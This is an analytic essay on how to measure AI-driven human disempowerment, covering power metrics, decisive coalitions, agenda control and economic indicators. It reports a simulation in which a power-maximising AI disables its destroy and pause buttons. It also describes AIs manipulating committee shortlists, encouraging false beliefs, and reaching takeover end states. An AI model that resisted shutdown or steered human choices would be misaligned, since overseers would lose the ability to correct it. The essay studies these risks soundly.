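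The aggregate also changes with the size of the population. One person with 3 bits has more aggregate power than two people with 3 bits each. If a population doubled and everyone kept their eight options, P would fall by 1 bit, the same as if everyone had lost half their options. P would rise if a person with no options died and the assessor stopped counting them. Averaging instead of summing would remove the effect of doubling, but then adding an all-powerful person would raise the score, which violates one of the axioms. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in very large settings.

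### A remote control without labels

Suppose an AI system gives a woman a remote control with 1,024 unlabelled buttons. Each would change the world in a different, visible way, and she can press only one. Her empowerment is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, because she could tell exactly which button she had pressed from what she sees afterwards. Her POWER is also very high, because Turner and colleagues' definition assumes that she presses the best button for whatever goal she has. Yet she has no idea which button would get her what she wants.

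Heitzig and Potham's measure can handle this case. If she has to guess, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting any particular outcome she wants, and her individual power is −10 bits. If the buttons were labelled, it would be 10 bits. If she could press buttons repeatedly and undo the effects, she could learn what they do and her power would rise, but she couldn't learn this way about a button with an irreversible effect, such as starting a war. A citizen who can appeal against any automated decision but can't find out which of forty forms starts which procedure is in a similar but milder position.

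The improvement depends on the assessor's model of human behaviour. An assessor who assumes that people always know which button to press would also give the unlabelled remote control 10 bits. The 2026 paper proves a similar general result, that individual power is at least as high as empowerment for a perfectly rational person making a single choice, if the chances are not squared.

Assumptions about behaviour affect the result even if every button has a label. Heitzig and Potham use a standard model in which people sometimes pick the wrong option. The right option gets a weight of e^β and each wrong one a weight of 1, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β at 3, the right option has a weight of about 20. A person then has 1.8 bits with five options and 2.4 bits with 19, but only 1.5 bits with 100, because the additional mistakes outweigh the extra choice. With β at 5, a person has 3.9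 bits with 19 options and 5.2 bits with 100.

Two assessors could therefore agree that a benefits office had increased its menu from 19 services to 100 and still disagree about whether this had empowered applicants. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know how often applicants choose wrongly, which they could find out by testing some of them.

### How the list of goals changes the score

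Suppose a man can have dinner at any of eight restaurants and always gets a table. With eight certain goals, he has 3 bits. In every restaurant, the waiter tosses a coin to decide whether he sits by the window. If the assessor lists each restaurant twice, once with a window seat and once without, there are sixteen goals with a 50% chance each. The squares of these probabilities add up to 4, so the man now has 2 bits, although only the assessor's list has changed.

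Heitzig and Potham intend uncertainty to reduce the score. In one of their examples, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses is worth 0. This is reasonable if the person choosing cares which outcome occurs, because the toss then decides something they would like to decide themselves. If they don't care, the lower score is misleading. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't include what people want.

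The sensitivity comes from squaring the chances. Without the squares, sixteen goals at 50% add up to 8, and the score stays at 3 bits. Empowerment also stays at 3 bits, because each of the sixteen outcomes still shows which restaurant the man chose. But dropping the squares removes the preference for reliable goals, and an assessor can still raise the score by splitting goals. If the man can choose both his restaurant and his seat, he scores 3 bits when the list includes only restaurants, and 4 bits when it includes each seat separately, because he then has sixteen certain goals.

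The formula also gives every goal the same weight. In its first year, the hypothetical tenants' association achieved all four of its small goals and two of its six large ones. If each large goal had a 1 in 3 chance, the squared probabilities add up to about 4.67, which gives 2.22 bits. By the tenth year, the association has no chance of influencing rents or demolitions, and its score is 2 bits. Unlike the success rate, the score falls, but only slightly. If a chatbot also helps the tenants defeat unlawful fees every time, they have five certain goals and 2.32 bits, so this one small gain raises the score by more than losing all the large goals lowered it.

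Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result, since some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, they suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. The score then depends on how finely the assessor's model divides the world into states. In their 2025 paper, they had rejected a similar approach, partly because it works badly when somebody makes the model more detailed, as the assessor did by adding window seats.

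They also mention replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by beliefs about what people want. Rents could then count for more than hallway lights, but losing control over rents would lower the score less if tenants had stopped caring about them, which brings back the problem of shrinking goals.

Counting goals that come true whatever a person does again confuses influence with satisfaction. In the hypothetical town of Ashby, residents have clean, cheap water without any say over it. Suppose an assessor lists eight such comforts as separate goals. A resident's chance of getting each one is 100%, so she has 3 bits, the same as the man with eight restaurants to choose from.

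The 2025 paper suggests fixing this by writing the goals so that every possible course of events meets exactly one. The resident's goals would then be complete alternatives, such as clean water with high bills or dirty water with low ones. Only one of these can happen, whatever she does, so she would have 0 bits. The 2026 axioms require only that every state meets at least one goal, so an assessor could follow them and still give her 3 bits.

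### From one room to a society

Nobody has a model of a society detailed enough to calculate human power for a country. An assessor would need a list of the country's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to every other, given what everyone does. If ten million adults each had only two possible actions, the number of combinations of actions would have about three million digits. The assessor would also need to know how people would behave if they had different goals, such as how dockworkers would act if they wanted to own the port.

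The measure doesn't have to be calculated exactly, because its formula mostly involves sums and averages, which a computer can estimate from samples. Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating the measure at scale and testing it, but that paper doesn't seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

The only experiment so far appears to be in their 2025 paper. In a simulated world of a few squares, a locked door separates a human from part of the space. The human can't open it, but a robot can fetch the key. The researchers trained the robot to increase the human's power, counting every open square as a possible goal, and never told it which square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

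This shows that software can calculate the measure and act on it in a tiny world. It doesn't test the aggregate across people, since only one human was present. The researchers also didn't compare the scores with any other assessment of power, so the work offers little evidence about whether the measure is valid. A more useful test might compare two versions of a small online community, one of which gives members more rights, and check whether the scores agree with what members achieve.

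Measuring this in smaller settings would be more realistic for now. In a housing block, an assessor could list forty goals, use past disputes to estimate each tenant's chances of reaching them, and repeat this every year with the same list and constants. One year's number would mean little, but a fall between years would be informative if it also appeared with several different lists.

### Human power as an objective for AI

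Heitzig and Potham designed the measure for an AI system to increase. They expect such a system to follow instructions, share resources fairly and ask for confirmation before acting. In their example, if a person makes a mistake one time in ten, the system asks once more before it obeys. But they also list effects that people may not want, and some of these reveal gaps in the measure.

In one example, an AI system's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100. The system has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. Heitzig and Potham's simulation suggests that it would disable the destroy button unless the person was very unlikely to press it, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. If the person had more than about a 1 in 11 chance of pausing it at each step, it would disable the pause button too. The person would then have lost command of the system,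 but their measured power would be higher than if the buttons worked.

Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when they increase human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This reply depends on how well the measure captures power, and they say it will "almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects". For this reason they don't want the system to pursue the highest possible score regardless of the consequences.

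An AI system that does research might also report findings that only it can understand. People would gain some power from its work, but the system would gain more. Since the measure covers only human power, it would rise even though people's share of influence had fallen. An assessor could detect this relative disempowerment only by also measuring the power of AI systems. In other situations, the system might encourage false beliefs about what other people will do, if those beliefs helped people coordinate.

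These effects are less worrying if an auditor uses the measure only to observe, because no one is trying to raise the score. They would matter again if a government made the score a target, since it could raise the score by adding easy goals to the list or offering more consumer choices in place of political ones.

### Goals that nobody can reach alone

The measure scores people individually, so it can give almost no weight to important things they win together. To work out one dockworker's chances of reaching a goal, Heitzig and Potham's method averages over the goals that everyone else might have. Suppose a strike succeeds only if ten workers join, and each of the other nine has an even chance of wanting what it would win. The strike then gives a single worker about a 1 in 500 chance of success. The method squares that chance, so the strike adds almost nothing to the worker's score. If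 the owner automated the port and strikes stopped working, every worker's score would barely change.

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest also calculating each group's power from the goals its members share, and including these results in the aggregate. This would capture the strike, but thirty people can form more than a billion groups, most of which could never act together. The assessor would need to know which groups can get their way against opposition, and that depends on rules about who decides.

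## Control as who can settle a decision

If a strike needs ten dockworkers, each has very little power alone, but any ten together can settle the matter. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions, calls such a group a decisive coalition. *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) defines the term for two options at a time. A coalition is decisive for x over y if the whole group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does, whatever everyone else prefers. If this holds for every pair of options, the coalition is simply decisive, and a single person with that power is a dictator.

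A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Suppose a port employs twelve dockworkers, and any ten of them, but no fewer, can win a pay rise by striking. Ten people can be chosen from twelve in 66 ways, so 66 minimal coalitions are decisive for the higher wage over the present one. After the owner automates the port, there are none. Counting coalitions therefore shows a loss that barely changes Heitzig and Potham's individual scores.

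### RAND's model

In April 2026, two researchers at the American research organisation RAND proposed measuring gradual disempowerment this way. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, want to track people's ability to make decisions together. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), an advocacy commentary on their report, paraphrases this as humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

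- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can settle a decision and how many such groups there are;
- the size of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many members have to agree;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

They also describe three ways in which AI can reduce people's power to decide. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles. (Bales uses "disenfranchisement" more narrowly, for humanity's loss of influence as a species.) In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain a say of their own. In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out.

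### A committee with AI members

For example, a committee of five people that decides by simple majority needs three votes, so it has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five. Adding two AI members raises the number of votes needed to four out of seven. If AI systems instead replace two of the five people, three votes are still enough.

| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All human | With one AI | With both AIs |
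|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Five people and two AIs | 4 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Three people and two AIs | 3 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

People hold 71% of the seats in the committee of seven, but only 14% of its minimal coalitions are all human. That doesn't mean they have lost 86% of their control. If the two new members were people from another department, it would still be true that only five of the 35 minimal coalitions consisted entirely of original members. In practice, four of the original members must now agree to act without the newcomers, where three used to be enough.

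The count of all-human coalitions also measures only people's power to act without AI, not their power to stop it. In the committee of five, the three remaining people can pass something without an AI vote only if they all agree, which is a serious loss. But the two AIs can't pass anything without a human vote, and in the committee of seven they need two human votes.

Suppose the original committee replaces its people with AIs one at a time, at a steady rate. The number of all-human minimal coalitions falls from 10 to 4, then to 1, then to 0. After the third replacement, the AIs can pass anything they agree on. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can detect a loss that speeds up or slows down. But here the count falls fastest at the start, even though the rate of replacement is constant. An auditor who saw six coalitions disappear in one year would need to know how the count responds to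 steady change before concluding that something unusual had happened.

### How much two AI votes are worth

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, proposed a way to give each member a share of the power, which a count of coalitions doesn't do. They applied it to the United States Congress, among other bodies. In their method, members join a coalition one at a time, and the member whose arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders of joining in which that member is pivotal.

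LibreTexts' *Calculating Power* gives the example of four members with 6, 4, 3 and 2 votes, where a coalition needs 8 to win. If the members with 3, 4 and 2 votes join in that order, the running total goes from 3 to 7 to 9, so the member with 2 votes is pivotal. Across all 24 orders, the member with 6 votes is pivotal in 12, and each of the others is pivotal in 4. Those three have the same index, 1/6, despite holding different numbers of votes, so the number of votes an AI system holds can be a poor guide to its power.

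In the committee of seven, each member has an index of 1/7 if they all vote separately, so the two AIs have 2/7 between them, which matches their share of the votes. If the AIs always vote together, they act as one member with two votes, and this pair is equally likely to join in any of six places. It is pivotal if two or three people have already joined, which is true in two of the six places, so its index is 1/3. In the committee of three people and two AIs, the same reasoning gives the pair an index of 1/2, although it holds only 2/5 of the votes.

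The pair of AIs gains power because the people don't always vote together. In the committee of seven, the pair settles every question on which the people split three to two. If all five people always voted the same way, the AIs would have no influence.

An auditor can test whether two AIs vote together by putting several hundred invented motions to both and comparing the answers. That would be much harder with human members, who would get tired and might guess the purpose. But the index assesses the rules before anyone knows what the committee will vote on, so it can't predict how much the AIs will influence any particular decision.

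### One coalition that decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state of this erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest monitoring how close a society or institution is to this state. In the interview, Boudreaux describes a state in which the AIs are in control and would have to decide to give power back.

The formal condition, as they summarise it, also fits arrangements that nobody would find alarming. If five people agree to act only unanimously, their single minimal coalition is all five of them, and it is decisive for every choice. The condition also fits a human dictatorship, where the single minimal coalition is the dictator.

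Arrow's theorem, one of the best-known results in social choice theory, leads to the same structure without any AI. The economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he wanted the rule to handle any preferences, always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's views of those two. He proved that for a finite group only a dictatorship meets all these conditions. *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2024) presents a version in which the decisive coalitions under such a rule are exactly those that contain the dictator.

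Bossert and Suzumura explain that if the rule has to be consistent only about strict preferences and may treat ties more loosely, the members shared by any two decisive coalitions must themselves form a decisive coalition. In a finite group, we can keep taking these overlaps until one smallest decisive coalition is left, which may have one member or several. Fairly ordinary demands for consistency therefore lead to this end state. Majority voting avoids it only because majorities can be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

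An auditor who found a single minimal coalition would therefore have to ask who was in it. But knowing its members isn't enough either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an article warning that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton" and sidestep human checks. If officials and soldiers had been able to block the leader's orders, replacing them with such a bureaucracy could leave a single minimal coalition with the leader as its only member. That coalition would be 100% human, although almost everyone in the country had lost their influence.

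### Choosing what people vote on

Now suppose the committee of five people has to choose one of ten plans for a piece of land, and an AI system shortlists two. The committee still has ten minimal coalitions, all human, and all three metrics are the same as before, even though the people can now choose between only two plans.

The AI may control most of the outcome, depending on what it knows. Suppose a majority of the committee would consistently rank the plans from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). An AI that knows this ranking and wants plan 9 can shortlist it with plan 10, and the committee will pick plan 9. By pairing the plan it wants with a worse one, the AI can get any plan except the last, even though it has no vote and the committee members vote freely.

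When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result without leaving any option out. In the encyclopedia's example, three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whichever option enters last will win.

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made the general argument in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Other researchers had studied power by observing who won open disagreements over decisions. Bachrach and Baratz replied that people also have power when they can keep a dispute from reaching a decision, so that only safe questions come up. In their example, a professor resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing when the meeting comes. A record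 of the votes would not show the dispute.

Moon and Boudreaux include agenda control in their model, but whether their metrics capture it depends on which options the auditor counts. Arrow's framework fixes the options and the people before anyone looks for a procedure, so an AI that shortlists the options does so before the analysis begins. To include the effect of shortlisting, an auditor can start with all ten plans. Before the AI shortlists two of them, any three people who agree can settle the choice between the plans in each of the 45 possible pairs. Afterwards, they can do so for only one pair. Bossert and Suzumura's definition for two options at a time lets the auditor record which choices a coalition can still settle.

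A quicker test is for the auditor to ask whether there is any plan that everyone could want and still not get. If all five people want plan 4 and the AI has left it out, they won't get it, so even the whole committee isn't decisive. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) similarly treats a deployed AI system as a rule that turns people's preferences into a choice, and judges the system by the requirements that social choice theorists set for such rules.

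No committee can compare a thousand plans, so somebody always has to shorten the list. Before AI, a planning officer may have picked the two finalists, so the AI should be compared with that officer. It also matters whether committee members can add a plan that isn't on the list. If any member can, and members have some way to hear about the omitted plans, the AI has mostly saved them reading time. To find out what the AI omitted, an auditor could give the same applications to a few experienced planners, ask each for a shortlist, and compare their shortlists with the AI's.

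### Shaping what people want

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that, besides winning open disputes and keeping disputes off the agenda, someone can have power over others by influencing what they want, so that they never have a complaint to raise.

Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities. East Chicago, in Indiana, passed a law against smoke in 1949. Neighbouring Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power kept the issue from coming up for years, although the company did little openly to prevent it. Nobody can observe what the people of Gary would have demanded without U.S. Steel, so a similar city next door is the nearest substitute.

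Coalition metrics don't capture the power to shape preferences, because social choice theory takes preferences as given. If an AI adviser persuades all five committee members to prefer plan 9, they will choose it from the full list of ten, and every coalition will be as decisive as before. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that this is a danger even with AI that does what people intend, because the solutions such systems favour increasingly influence what people choose. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

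An auditor could adapt Crenson's comparison by giving two similar committees the same ten plans, providing only one committee with an AI adviser, and comparing what the committees ask for before they vote. A consistent difference would show that the adviser influences preferences, but not that the influence is harmful, since the adviser might have pointed out that plan 4 would flood.

### Influence without a vote

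A committee member who employs two of the others may be able to settle every question alone, even though the rules give the committee ten minimal coalitions. The Shapley-Shubik index also omits this influence, because it covers only the votes that the rules give each member. The auditor could look at voting records, but three people who always vote together may be obeying one of them or may just agree. Coalition metrics can include informal influence if the auditor replaces the official rules with an estimate of who can get their way, but the results will be only as good as that estimate.

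Advice that people always follow is a harder case. Suppose an AI without a vote has advised a committee for ten years, and the committee has accepted every recommendation. The AI isn't necessarily decisive, because a decisive member gets its way even when the others want something else, and the committee may have agreed with the advice every time. In *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions*, Pacuit and Holliday (2020) stress that the theory has to distinguish grades of decisiveness. An adviser whom people follow only until they disagree has much less power than one they would follow anyway, but the auditor can't tell which kind this AI is from ten years of minutes that show only acceptance.

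Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. An override rate of zero may mean that people approve recommendations without checking them, or that the advice is excellent, so trends in all three measures are more informative than any single figure.

People may also become less able to tell when they should disagree. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which people's shared general knowledge can eventually vanish even though AI gives each of them good personal advice. In the model, more accurate AI makes people better off only up to a point. The result is theoretical, but if it's right, the committee could keep its full power to reject the advice while its members gradually stopped knowing when they should,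 and none of the coalition metrics would change.

Markets are the worst fit, because nobody votes in them. Treating money as votes does not solve this, because a shopper with 1% of the money still gets roughly 1% of the goods, while a voter on the losing side gets nothing. If consumer spending fell from about 70% of American output to 20%, firms would turn most of their efforts towards other buyers, and households would lose much of their influence over what the economy produces. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics could not count that loss, because a market has no vote for a coalition to win and no threshold for it to meet.

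Suppose five shipping companies each decide whether to automate, and each board controls its own company. All five might prefer an industry in which nobody automated, and still automate because they expect the others to. They have no procedure for deciding jointly, and competition law may forbid them to create one. *human empowerment in an ai society*, an essay on LessWrong, counts cases like this as disempowerment, in which every participant loses power at once and the system settles into a state that none of them wanted. The industry as a whole had no decisive coalition before AI and has none afterwards, so the metrics would not change. Yet Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of competition is the main cause of gradual disempowerment.

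### Where an auditor could start

The approach works best where written rules specify who has to agree. Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They further recommend regular checks on whether organisations could restore human decision-making.

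Company boards have clear rules and written minutes, so it is easy to count the coalitions that can settle a decision, but the count may not be very informative. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, so the voting members of those boards will stay human however much they rely on AI. An auditor should instead look at who prepares the papers directors read before a meeting. If an AI system drafts them, the auditor could check how many of the options managers originally considered remain in the papers, and how often a director adds one.

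Benefit decisions would be a more useful place to begin, because there are many of them and mistakes do serious harm. Dutch software flagged benefit applicants with minimal human intervention. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, the resulting false accusations reached more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. In the United States, the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, reports that federal agencies now use AI in benefits programmes that serve millions of people and in deciding who gets federal grants.

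Suppose a welfare office used to require a caseworker and a supervisor to agree before it accused anyone of fraud, so those two people were the only minimal coalition. The office then lets its software issue accusations on its own, while the staff keep their power to do so. This adds a second minimal coalition, made up entirely of AI. An auditor who checked only whether people could still make the decision would find nothing wrong, even though families can now be accused without two people agreeing to it. For decisions that can hurt people, the auditor should therefore check whether every minimal coalition includes a person, and separately count the minimal coalitions that can cancel an accusation.

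In a military approval chain, everyone usually has to agree. If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a commander must all approve an air strike, the chain has one minimal coalition of three people. Replacing the analyst and the lawyer with AI systems leaves one minimal coalition with one person in it. A rule requiring a human in every decisive coalition would still allow this, because the commander can refuse, but a rule requiring two humans would not. Which rule is better depends on what the second person can do. A lawyer who can read the file and object is a safeguard, while a second officer who sees only the AI's summary adds very little protection. The auditor would also need to know who picks the targets. If the AI proposes them, the commander can reject any target on the list but may never hear about the alternatives.

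## Tracking indicators without a settled definition

Statistical offices publish unemployment rates every month, although economists disagree about who counts as unemployed. The usual definition covers people who have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. Suppose a town has 600 people in work, 30 looking for work, and 20 who want a job but have given up looking. The usual rate is 30 out of 630, or 4.8%. If ten of the 30 also give up, it falls to 3.2%, although nobody has found a job. Counting everyone without a job who wants one gives 7.7% in both cases. The United States publishes six rates, some broader than others, so readers can see how much the rate depends on the definition.

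Researchers could track people's influence in the same way, by publishing several figures before anyone has agreed which is best.

### The case for starting now

Some researchers would settle the definition first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even within military AI, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. As the concept becomes clearer, researchers could work on detecting it, perhaps with time-series forecasts or studies that follow the same institutions for years. This order makes sense because researchers without a clear definition may spend a decade collecting the wrong data.

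Some figures are lost unless someone records them at the time. In 2036, a researcher could look up how many benefit claims an office refused in 2026, but not how long caseworkers spent reading each one.

Slow trends also take many readings to confirm. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human share of deciding groups over time because no single change in a gradual process looks catastrophic. Suppose an indicator falls by one point a year, while ordinary variation puts each reading about two points above or below the trend. After three annual readings, the estimated trend has a standard error (its typical error) of 1.4 points a year, which is larger than the trend. After six readings the error is about 0.5, and after ten it is about 0.2. Someone who starts measuring in 2026 could therefore be fairly sure of the decline by about 2031, but someone who first spends five years on the definition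 would have to wait until about 2036, unless the figures already existed.

Indicators tracked from 2026 can show whether things get worse after that, but not how much people had already lost. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that society serves people fairly well today. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if this is inaccurate, everything that follows from it needs re-examining, including the policies based on it.

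### What the 2025 paper would track

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for three domains. For the economy, they want to track labour's share of output, AI's share counted separately from labour and capital, and who makes economic decisions. For culture, they would look at who creates widely consumed content, how close people's relationships with AI become, and how culture passes from one person to another. They also want more tests of whether AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent new ideologies. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, AI's role in law, policy and security, and how much voting and other democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

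Each of these indicators can change for reasons that have little to do with people losing influence. The table covers most of the indicators. Labour's share of income and the share of content generated by AI have enough data to examine separately.

| Domain | Indicator | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of output | Prices. If AI services become 90% cheaper and firms use five times as many, spending on them halves while AI does more of the work. |
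| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make | What a firm counts as one decision, since it can split a single choice into a hundred automated steps |
| Economy | Spending by AI systems without supervision | Inflation, or higher limits on purchases whose rules people have set in detail |
| Economy | Wealth in AI-heavy industries compared with human-centred ones | Share prices, which can double or halve without any change in who decides |
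| Culture | Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Loneliness that began earlier, or people becoming more willing to admit to such relationships |
| Culture | How culture passes between people | A change in how a social network ranks posts |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Longer laws may close loopholes, and AI may help citizens understand them |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy and security forces | New disclosure rules, which reveal uses that already existed |
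| Politics | How well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes | Coincidence, when governments and voters change their minds because of the same events |

Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track effects that pass from one domain to another, for example by analysing how much AI takes part in lobbying and financial regulation. An indicator for one domain can look healthy even when what protects it has moved to another domain. In the state that lives on AI profits, a report on household incomes alone would show no problem.

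*The Agentic Economy* (2026) similarly argues that no single indicator captures the spread of AI agents, because the evidence lies in separate kinds of statistics. It therefore puts corporate investment in AI, which was $252.3 billion in 2024, next to firms' use of AI, robot installations and the electricity that data centres use. These figures measure the size of the economic change but not who controls it.

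### Labour's share

Kulveit and colleagues write that labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for non-farm businesses was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century and had fallen to about 54% by the third quarter of 2025. The two figures differ because they cover different parts of the economy, and because statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the van and tools.

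Most of the decline in the narrower series came before 2022, so the recent wave of AI can't have caused it. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies with few employees. Labour's share also often rises early in a recession because profits fall faster than wages, but few people would say workers gain influence then.

Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. Output then triples to 300, while labour's share halves to 30%. Workers now receive 90, so their income has risen by half:

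new labour income / old labour income = (0.30 × 300) / (0.60 × 100) = 1.5

Whenever workers' share of income halves, output has to more than double for them to be better off. If the share fell to 10%, output would have to grow more than sixfold. The income of people who own land, shares and other capital rises more than fivefold, from 40 to 210.

If workers go from having 60 out of 100 to having 90 out of 300, whether they lose influence depends on what they want to do with the money. They can buy more clothes and medicine, because factories can make more of them. But when they bid for something scarce, what they can get depends on how much the other bidders have. If the price of city land rose in line with output, workers could afford only half as much land as before. How much others have also matters when people buy advertising during an election campaign, or try to persuade a firm to design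 its products for them rather than for other customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this pattern relative disempowerment, and they warn that growth and apparent prosperity could mask it.

It also matters who receives the other 210. If workers own half of all capital through pension funds, they receive 195 out of 300, or 65%. Before the change they would have received 80 out of 100. Their share of income has still fallen, but much less than labour's share. An average can also hide losses. If only half of the workers still have jobs, they earn three times as much as before and the others earn nothing. So a statistical office that tracks labour's share should also publish the share of all income that goes to households, and how evenly that income is spread among them.

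### Taxes on labour

The share of government revenue that comes from taxes on work bears more directly on politics. In the 2024 budget year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue. This figure overstates the dependence on work, since individuals also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. Higher tariffs would also lower it, even if who does the work stayed the same.

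Even a policy meant to protect people could lower the labour share of revenue. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and recommends that governments pass such laws before AI removes their incentive to look after citizens. If the tax raised a lot of money, the labour share would drop at once. Supporters could point to the money going to citizens, and a critic could answer that the government now needs those citizens less. Both would be right about the figures, but they would still need to know whether citizens can stop the government from keeping the money, which the tax accounts don't record.

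### The AI share of what people read

A study of American court filings provides one of the clearer measurements of AI's share of written material. A detector flagged 18% of sampled complaints from early 2026. It flagged only one in 800 documents from before 2023, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write one, so false positives can explain very little of the 18%. The detector may miss complaints that people edited after AI drafted them, so the true share could well be higher.

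AI's role is easier to measure in a court than in a culture, because a court keeps every document. On the open web, the result depends on whether researchers count what is published or what is read. Suppose a site has 900 articles written by AI, with ten readers each, and 100 written by people, with 1,000 readers each. AI then accounts for 90% of the articles but about 8% of the reading. Kulveit and colleagues specifically ask about widely consumed content, and measuring that requires audience data, most of which the platforms hold.

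Even a perfect count would not show whether authors had lost anything. The green-card applicants in Vermont, for example, gained influence by using AI to write to the courts.

### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies report the most dramatic adoption figures. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its own systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% that February, though people still supervise the work.

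The 80% figure is the share of code that Claude types, so it doesn't show that engineers write less than they used to. Suppose they wrote 100,000 lines a month when they wrote nearly everything. If the total rises to 500,000 lines and Claude writes 80% of them, the engineers still write 100,000. The share can also rise because AI uses more lines than a person would for the same function.

The 26% figure is closer to a measure of control, since it is about who directs the work. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a later model might rate the same project differently. The company could check this by having people rate a mixed sample of projects from February and August without seeing the dates. The figure also comes from a single AI company, so it is much better evidence of how far delegation can go than of how far it has gone elsewhere.

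### What adoption figures leave out

The main objection to all of these figures is that they measure only how much AI does. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on LessWrong, argues that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily have lost anything important, and many would be glad of the help.

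Two programmers who each let AI write 80% of their code would give the same answer to a survey about adoption, however much control they keep. One might decide what the program should do, read the result and be able to rewrite any part of it in an afternoon. The other might accept whatever runs, be unable to explain it to a customer, and have to close the business if the AI supplier raised its prices tenfold.

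Business surveys can easily lose the distinction. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which rates companies' progress with AI, asks what fraction of recurring decisions AI recommends or makes. The answers range from none, through 10–30% "AI recommended" with human approval, to over 55% fully automated, with people reviewing only exceptions. A firm in which AI recommends 80% of decisions and a person approves every one fits none of these answers, because each combines the share of decisions with the kind of supervision. The scoring also runs in the opposite direction from a disempowerment index, with the most automated firms getting the highest score, 9, and firms where people make every decision getting 1.

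A survey meant to detect disempowerment would ask separately how many decisions AI recommends, who can refuse them, how often they do, and what would happen if the firm had to manage without AI for a month.

The LessWrong post adds its own suggestions. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a particular job, asking whether they feel disempowered or testing whether they can still predict what a system will do. As an example, the post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with one who types prompts and picks from the results. Researchers could also slip in cases that a human overseer ought to reject and see whether the overseer notices.

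None of these four methods is sufficient alone. Self-reports can mislead because users tend to view potentially disempowering conversations favourably at the time, as Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* found. People can also predict an outcome without having any influence over it. One commenter on the post noted that planted cases mostly catch the failures testers expect, and would miss an overseer who spots the problem but keeps quiet because of the legal liability. Interviews are probably the best of the four for explaining an adoption figure, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers could afford them only in a few sectors.

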